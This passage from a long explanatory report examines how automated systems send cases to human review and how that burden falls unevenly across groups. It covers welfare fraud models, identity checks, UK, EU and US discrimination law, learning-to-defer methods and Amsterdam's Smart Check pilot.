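| Hand over white defendants only | All four | About 25% of all defendants |
| Hand over an equal share of each | All four | About 25% of each group |

The first rule was much stricter towards Black defendants than towards white ones. The other three mainly handed over people with very high or very low scores. When the system handed over only white defendants, 67% of them had to wait for another decision. Someone might reasonably object to being told that they must wait because their clear score would have unbalanced the statistics.

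Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equality among the software's decisions guarantees nothing about the whole process. How much an escalation burdens the person also affects how one should count errors. Suppose software refuses half of a group's genuine users and escalates the rest. Its error rate is 100% if we count only the people it decided on, but 50% if we count escalated people as correctly handled. The rate is again 100% if we count every genuine user the software fails to approve as an error. If the software approved the second half instead of escalating them, all three methods would give 50%.

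The second method may suit a patient who needs one more cheap, accurate test, but it would be a poor way to count defendants who stay in jail until another hearing. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the whole process might be "procedurally fair" if the later decision-maker never erred, though even an error-free reviewer couldn't give defendants back the time they spent waiting in jail.

### Choosing a standard for each route

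In a fallback, the operator isn't accusing anyone, and the cause is often a poor camera or an unfamiliar document, so differences in fraud between groups have little bearing on who should wait. The natural standard is equal expected burden, since an operator can often speed up review long before it can replace a document reader. But an operator that relied only on this standard might hire more staff instead of replacing bad software. A limit on the ratio between groups' wrongful escalation rates would prevent that, and the US identity guidelines already set one for face matching, at 25% above the overall rate. Some gaps will remain where one group's cases are harder, as with the older pupils, but they are easier to accept when review takes minutes.

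Hit rates are of little use for judging fallback. An impostor may be as likely as anyone else to take a blurred photograph, so the number of impostors in the queue is almost no evidence of whether the software treats genuine users equally.

Referral is harder, because the agency claims that some people's cases carry more risk, and it may be right. The best target is equal wrongful escalation rates and equal catch rates across groups, while letting hit rates vary with base rates. If the model can't achieve this, the agency should have to use random checks to show how much more fraud the extra reviews find. A test like DWP's, which checks only whether referrals and hit rates rise together, skips this step.

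Defenders of a single threshold can answer that it treats everyone alike, because two people with a 20% risk get the same treatment and a gap between groups only reflects their risks. Critics reply that an honest person shouldn't face more checks because of what similar people have done. They disagree about whether a score is evidence about the person or only about people who resemble them. An income that doesn't match the tax records concerns the claimant's own case, unlike their age or the distance to their parents' home. The more a model relies on traits like age and distance, the stronger the critics' argument becomes, even if the model's scores are well calibrated.

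With appeals, a higher escalation rate can be better, because the person has asked for a reviewer. The measure that matters is the share of mistaken decisions that someone puts right:

correction rate = *u* × *p* × *q*,

where *u* is the share of people wrongly refused who appeal, *p* is the share of those appeals that reach a competent person, and *q* is the share of those that the person decides correctly. In the earlier content moderation example, the correction rates were 40% and 10% only because one group appealed less. Training reviewers would do nothing to close that gap. An operator could do so by making appeals easier to find or by checking a sample of decisions that nobody has contested.

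### Indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies a practice to everyone, the practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act sets no numerical test for this. A shared threshold is a practice applied to everyone. The disadvantage could be a refusal or, as Sargeant and colleagues argue, the review itself. Their argument brings the legal idea closer to equal burden than to equal final outcomes.

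In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. The case was about a promotion test that older candidates and candidates from ethnic minorities passed less often, for reasons nobody had identified. The ruling could matter a great deal for software whose workings an agency keeps secret, but a claimant would still need figures for each group, which are often missing.

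Most of the argument would then probably be about justification. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so a court would ask whether the system serves it, whether a less harmful method would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. To judge that, the court would need the catch rate, the wrongful escalation rate and the burden of a review. The Act's definition of race includes nationality, so the referral ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals could support a claim, even though DWP warns against using nationality as a substitute for race. DWP could reply that referral usually adds a day. Its position would be weaker if claimants could show that a retrained model would catch as much fraud with a smaller gap between groups.

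EU law has a similar structure. A practice that disadvantages one group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. But the coverage is patchier. The EU's race directive applies to social protection and to goods and services, but it excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. EU rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation mainly concern employment, though many member states' own laws go further.

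### Disparate impact in the United States

American lawyers call the equivalent idea disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted it for employment in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

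The best-known test for the first step is the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

The rule was designed for hiring and works badly for escalation. If "selection" means getting through without a review, the first identity check passes, because 84.4% of group B and 94.3% of group A get through, a ratio of 0.90. Yet genuine users in group B are three times as likely to go to review. The model for Universal Credit advances would also pass. It referred people aged 55–65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35–44, but it referred so few people that the older group's chance of avoiding a referral was at least 96% of the younger group's. When a bad outcome is rare, comparing how often each group avoids it will miss even a large difference in how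 often each group experiences it.

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, including many state benefit agencies. The department argued that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unintended effects pushes organisations to make decisions based on race. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already stopped private plaintiffs from enforcing those regulations, so the change removed the main remaining route, which was enforcement by the department itself.

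Other agencies followed in 2026. The Department of Transportation made a similar change to its rules. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that schools' policies will now count as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

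In June 2026, the Justice Department turned to employment, where Congress has written disparate impact into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declares the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. In its view, disparate impact should create liability only where it indicates likely intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and selection tests would be presumed job-related.

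Former agency leaders dispute this, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They cite decades of Supreme Court decisions that enforced disparate impact without finding a constitutional conflict. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

Federal agencies are moving to drop the guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of them in November, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reported in July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for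 review. These changes do not repeal the 1991 statute, so workers can still bring claims, and courts will decide how much weight the opinion deserves.

A taxpayer challenging the racial gap in audits would have a harder case. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection doesn't prohibit a neutral policy merely because it affects one race more, so the taxpayer would have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

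### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Setting a different threshold for each group would make several of the standards easier to meet, but it is often unlawful. In American employment, the U.S. Code (2011) prohibits different cutoff scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out the method Canetti and colleagues use to equalise hit rates. Outside employment, a public agency that classifies people by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, which means it must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. Wanting statistics to match across groups is very unlikely to count as a compelling interest.

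The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could be at legal risk if it adjusted a threshold that applied to everyone in order to narrow a racial gap. The Supreme Court's majority in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) took a narrower position. It ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better, but on the ground that the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable.

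British law also treats a stricter threshold for one race or sex as direct discrimination, which an organisation generally can't justify. But it can justify direct age discrimination if it is proportionate, so DWP might lawfully use a separate threshold for older claimants if it could show that the model overestimates their risk. Organisations may also treat disabled people more favourably, and often have a duty to make reasonable adjustments for them, such as letting someone who can't hold still for a selfie go straight to human review.

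An operator can avoid classifying people by race or sex by varying the threshold according to something else, such as document type or image quality. But if people from one ethnic group more often hold the documents that face the stricter threshold, a British operator would still have to justify the practice as proportionate.

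## Ways to make escalation more even

An operator can act before the software scores a case, when setting the threshold for review, or after a case joins the queue. Changes at the first two stages can spare people a review altogether, while changes at the third don't alter the number of reviews but can make each one shorter or less harmful.

### Before the software scores a case

The cheapest remedy is often to let people take a second photograph. Suppose bad images cause 10 of the 15 percentage points in group B's wrongful escalation rate and 2 of the 5 points in group A's, and half of the people affected succeed on a second try. Group B's rate falls by 5 points to 10%, and group A's falls by 1 point to 4%, but the ratio between them only drops from 3 to 2.5. Impostors also get a second try, so the operator has to limit the number of attempts.

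Wider training data helps when a group's cases are unfamiliar to the model. *Too Much of the Same* describes models trained to sort images of galaxies into two types and pass the hardest 10% to a person. When the researchers removed training examples of one type, its share of the escalated images rose from 51% to 90% under one method and from 46% to 67% under another. The types were the answers the models chose between, not groups of people, but a group with few training examples could face the same problem.

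An operator that buys its software usually can't retrain it, so it has to choose well at the start. In the US government's test of remote identity checks, a system called Marmot rejected fewer genuine users than one called Dingo and showed no clear gap between groups, so a buyer could have chosen Marmot over Dingo without a trade-off.

Repairing a system after buying it may achieve little. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested several repairs on early warning systems that vendors control. One was to search for a single threshold that would balance accuracy against equal flagging rates. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original, but one threshold could not equalise the rates of groups with different base rates. Another was to recalibrate the scores separately for each group. For every well-represented group, this produced almost the same decisions as ordinary calibration.

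### Thresholds and limits for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise escalation directly, where the law allows it. In the earlier example of two score curves, a threshold of 0.60 escalated 2.3% of genuine users in group A and 15.9% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.48 would reduce its rate to 2.3%.

A lower threshold for group B weakens security. If impostors in both groups score 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, reducing the threshold from 0.60 to 0.48 raises the share of impostors who pass from 2.3% to 21.2%. Impostors could also learn to pose as members of group B.

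Instead of choosing thresholds, an operator can fix the share of each group that goes to review and let an algorithm work out the rest. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) does this. For each group *s*, the operator sets a limit α*ₛ* such that

P(escalate | group *s*) ≤ α*ₛ*,

and the algorithm then minimises errors among the cases it decides, while giving "yes" answers at the same rate in every group. That second condition normally makes a classifier less accurate. The paper shows that if all groups share the same limit, raising it can restore the lost accuracy, because reviewers take over more of the hard cases. Fairness among the automated decisions is then paid for in human reviews. The limit also applies to a group's whole escalation rate, so genuine users in one group could still face more reviews than those in another.

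More recent work is similar to this method but does not repeat it. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) adjusts an existing model's output and handles a cap on total escalations and several fairness rules in one framework. The same mathematics could also handle a cap for each group. *Knowing When to Defer* notes that a strict limit for each school cohort would need separate thresholds, but leaves testing this to future work.

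*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that earlier methods, including some that balance abstention across groups, check only broad groups and can miss gaps between smaller ones. Its method abstains only where the evidence rules out every consistent answer. If a subgroup is too small to judge alone, the method draws on the larger groups that contain it, so people aren't sent to review just because their subgroup is small. This removes one cause of unequal escalation, but it doesn't cap any group's escalation rate.

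Escalating more cases is a poor substitute for these limits. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for measuring uncertainty, found that abstaining reliably reduced errors but had an inconsistent effect on the balance of outcomes between groups. On five of the six fairness measures it reports, the best method was one that never abstained.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for who will review the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. The model would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's answer.

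Their method, learning to defer, trains the model and the escalation rule together to minimise the errors of the whole system. For case *i*, let *yᵢ* be the right answer, *mᵢ* the model's answer and *dᵢ* the reviewer's. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if the system escalates the case and 0 if it doesn't. The system minimises

Σ*ᵢ* [(1 − *sᵢ*) ℓ(*yᵢ*, *mᵢ*) + *sᵢ* ℓ(*yᵢ*, *dᵢ*) + *sᵢ*γ],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and γ is a fixed cost for each review. The ordinary reject option is the special case in which the reviewer is equally reliable on every case.

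To make final decisions fairer, Madras and colleagues add a further penalty,

α × ½ (|FP*ᴬ* − FP*ᴮ*| + |FN*ᴬ* − FN*ᴮ*|),

where FP and FN are each group's false positive and false negative rates after any review. A larger α puts more weight on equal error rates and less on accuracy.

Suppose the software would be wrong on 30% of a certain kind of case in both groups, while reviewers would be wrong on 10% of these cases in group A and 40% in group B. The system picks the option with the lower expected error, after adding a penalty of 0.05 for each review. For group A, the total is 0.15 for review and 0.30 for the software, so the system escalates. For group B, the total for review is 0.45, so the software decides. Each group gets the more accurate decision-maker, but people in group A have to wait, and people in group B are three times as likely to get a wrong answer. Training the reviewers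 would help group B more than any change to the escalation rule.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal records and health insurance data, using other models as stand-ins for the reviewers. In one test, they flipped 30% of the reviewers' decisions about younger defendants or male patients. The system learned to send fewer of those people to review, and at each escalation rate it was more accurate than a system that ignored the reviewers' weaknesses. When the reviewers were heavily biased, it escalated the two groups at different rates to counteract the bias. Learning to defer can therefore make final decisions more equal by escalating some groups more often than others. This fits a fairness standard based on outcomes but may breach one based on burden.

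### Adding limits on workload and error

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, add two constraints to the basic problem. Let *r* be 1 if the system escalates a case, and let *ŷ* be the final answer, whoever gives it. The system should

minimise P(*ŷ* ≠ *y*)

subject to P(*r* = 1) ≤ β

and P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | group *a*) = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | everyone else) for every group *a*.

The first constraint keeps the number of reviews within what staff can handle, and the second requires equal error rates. Neither prevents a small group from receiving a heavy share of the reviews. In the first identity-check example, a limit of 10% would allow 1,111 reviews, enough to cover all 1,010 of group B's cases. An operator could prevent this by adding a limit for each group, P(*r* = 1 | group *a*) ≤ β*ₐ*.

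Such problems are hard to solve exactly. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a perfect pair of linear rules exists, no fast method can guarantee finding a pair that does much better than guessing, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They offer an exact method for problems of moderate size and an approximate one for larger problems.

Charusaie and Samadi prove a similar result for any fixed rule with a limit on reviews, and avoid it by letting the system make some choices at random. This makes the mathematics manageable, but two people with identical cases may be treated differently, which a public agency could find hard to defend.

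A newer system does not need to know each person's group when it decides. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train one model for each patient group, then train a "gate" that uses only the image to choose among the models, a clinician or a combination. The operator sets the minimum share of cases that the models must handle. The researchers compared the system with a version of Madras and colleagues' method, using a score out of 100 that rises with accuracy and falls with gaps between groups. The score covers every level of clinician involvement.

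| Images | Groups compared | Fair learning to defer | New system |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Skin lesions | Sex | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Mammograms | Age | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Sex | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Race | 90.8 | 92.2 |

The clinicians in this test were simulated, with fixed accuracies of 92% to 98% and random errors. Real reviewers tend to struggle with the same blurred or unusual cases as the software, which would reduce the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap in errors between groups, but the bound is loose if the models and the clinicians both do badly on one group. Because the workload limit covers all patients together, the system could still send one group to clinicians much more often.

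Few agencies have the data to use any of these methods. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer needs a reviewer's decision on every training case, but real reviewers see only the cases an earlier system chose. A model that has learned to leave some cases to people is also of little use on those cases if staff are suddenly unavailable. An agency could start by having reviewers decide a random sample of ordinary cases, which would at least show where reviewers do better than the software and for which groups.

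### Making a review less costly

Extra staff shorten the wait for both groups. In the earlier queue example with 9.5 arrivals an hour, raising capacity from 10 cases an hour to 11 would cut the mean time from two hours to 40 minutes. Genuine users would then lose an average of 2 minutes in group A and 6 in group B, so the gap would shrink from 12 minutes to 4.

A time limit helps only if something happens when it expires. Suppose the operator of that two-hour queue approved every case still open after four hours. Nobody would wait longer than four hours, but about 13.5% of cases would reach the limit, so roughly 12 of the 88 impostors in the first identity-check example would be approved without a reviewer's decision. The clock should stop while the operator is waiting for the applicant, or impostors could be approved by replying slowly.

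When an agency cannot avoid a longer review, it can pay part of the claim in the meantime. Suppose it refers 100 claims for £500 each, 20 of them are fraudulent, and it later recovers a quarter of what it pays to fraudsters. Paying every claim in full immediately would lose £7,500, or about £94 for each of the 80 genuine claimants spared the wait. Paying only the first £100 of each claim would lose £1,500, or about £19 per genuine claimant, and might cover food until the decision. The Dutch childcare scandal shows the danger of paying first, so the agency should reclaim money only after it has found fraud or ineligibility, not because a claimant failed to answer a letter.

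Accepting other kinds of proof, such as a landlord's letter or a statement from a social worker, shortens reviews for people who lack the usual documents. An operator can tell applicants about these alternatives before the review starts, so that they don't find out only after a refusal. Reviewers need training to judge this kind of proof, and they will still accept some forged letters.

Random checks can also spread the burden and make being selected imply less suspicion. The table uses the first identity-check example, in which the system escalates 738 people. One option is to also review a random 5% of the people the system would have let through. Another is to review only a random half of the people the system flags and use the time saved for random checks of everyone else.

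| Policy | Reviews | Genuine users reviewed, A | Genuine users reviewed, B | Catch rate | Impostors among those reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged cases only | 738 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 80% | 11.9% |
| Add random checks | 1,257 | 9.8% | 19.3% | 81% | 7.1% |
| Swap half for random checks | 738 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 41% | 6.1% |

Adding random checks cuts the ratio between the groups from 3 to about 2, but only by reviewing more people, including more from group B. Swapping relieves group B but cuts the catch rate by about half. Under either policy, the operator can truthfully tell people that it may have picked them by chance. Neither policy is a good way to even out burdens on its own. A small random share is easier to justify because it also provides the only sound measure of the system's errors.

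### Amsterdam's Smart Check trial

Until 2007, Amsterdam officials visited the home of every welfare applicant. Caseworkers later picked out suspicious applications instead, and in 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over that first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

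The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit them at home.

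The city left out gender and nationality, and dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022, it argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that staff had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

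The city then chose to define fairness as the model wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escalation rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
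| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful escalation rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who weren't Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. The two measures differ because staff judged more of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, so the wrongful flags were spread over fewer innocent people. A defender of the model could instead cite the hit rate, which was higher for non-Dutch applicants.

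These results came from a test without consequences for applicants. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged. Besides the gap by citizenship, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged people, which few agencies do before replacing caseworkers. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

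To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applications worthy of investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for the other applications. For example, suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had applications worthy of investigation. Giving the 40 a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes each group count as 50. With the opposite weights on the remaining applications, nationality no longer predicts whether an application is worthy of investigation, so the model is less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality.

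On the old applications, this almost eliminated the gap by nationality, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But as a side effect, the gap in hit rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

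The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

Accounts of the pilot disagree. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison with caseworkers relies on different applications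 from an earlier period.

The city may have called the bias result inconclusive because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10.0% of women and 8.2% of men, a relative difference of 22%. The gap would be 1.8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so chance alone could have produced it. The excess of flags is simpler to explain, because a model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. A higher threshold could have corrected that.

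Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He told a council meeting a few months later that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias" in the algorithm. The city council backed his decision in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

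Critics say fair scoring failed in the trial despite unusually good conditions. The city had consulted experts, published its methods, removed sensitive features and corrected the bias it found, but a new bias appeared as soon as the model scored new applicants. De Zwart thinks tuning could not have fixed a system that judges people by others' past behaviour. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

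Others can fairly reply that the testing worked. Amsterdam set a standard in advance, checked the model against it on live cases, and stopped after screening only a small number of people. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years. Amsterdam's tests also exposed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

The second reading is persuasive about the model but much less so about what followed. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased, and repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". If a city requires its software to be fair but doesn't measure whether its staff are, it may end up with the less fair of the two. The trial also shows that a correction that works on old cases needs a live test large enough to tell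 a new bias from chance.

### What operators would have to publish

Outsiders could judge the Amsterdam model because the city released far more information than most operators do. To judge a system in regular use, they would need at least the following figures for each group.

| Figures | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Cases received, and escalations by route | Who goes to review, and why |
| Results of a random sample of cases | Wrongful escalation and catch rates |
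| Median wait, longest waits and the number who gave up | How heavy the burden is |
| Reviewers' decisions, and second reviews of a sample | Hit rates and reviewers' errors |
| Appeals, how many reached a person, and reversals | Whether people can get mistakes corrected |

It is important to measure each route separately because two groups can have the same total escalation rate for different reasons. If fallback affects 1% of group A and 4% of group B, while referral affects 4% of group A and 1% of group B, both groups have an escalation rate of 5%. But group B needs a better camera or document reader, while group A needs a better fraud model.

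Figures for small groups need margins of error. Combining several years of data would narrow those margins and make it harder to identify anyone from the published numbers.

The greatest obstacle is that many operators don't know which group a person belongs to. They may never have asked, the law may restrict what data they can keep, or people may prefer not to tell an agency that could investigate them. Operators can work around this in several ways, but each has a weakness.

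- Asking a random sample of people after their cases are closed gives direct answers, but those who had a bad experience may be the least willing to reply.
- Estimating group membership from names or postcodes needs no questions at all. The US tax study showed that researchers can put upper and lower bounds on the resulting error, though the method works poorly for groups whose names and addresses aren't distinctive.
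- Collecting group data only for training and testing keeps it out of individual decisions. Zhang and colleagues' system works this way, but someone still has to gather and protect the data.
- Running outsiders' tests on the operator's own computers lets the operator share totals without releasing anyone's records.

Amsterdam took the last approach. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them. The city returned counts of right and wrong flags, with applicants grouped in eight ways, including by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. The counts covered each stage of the project and the model before and after reweighting. They were enough for the journalists to discover the gap affecting parents.

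The journalists had to trust the city, which could have supplied false numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier figures, and rounding could not explain the differences. A regulator or auditor with a legal right to inspect the records could run the same tests without relying on the operator to report the results.
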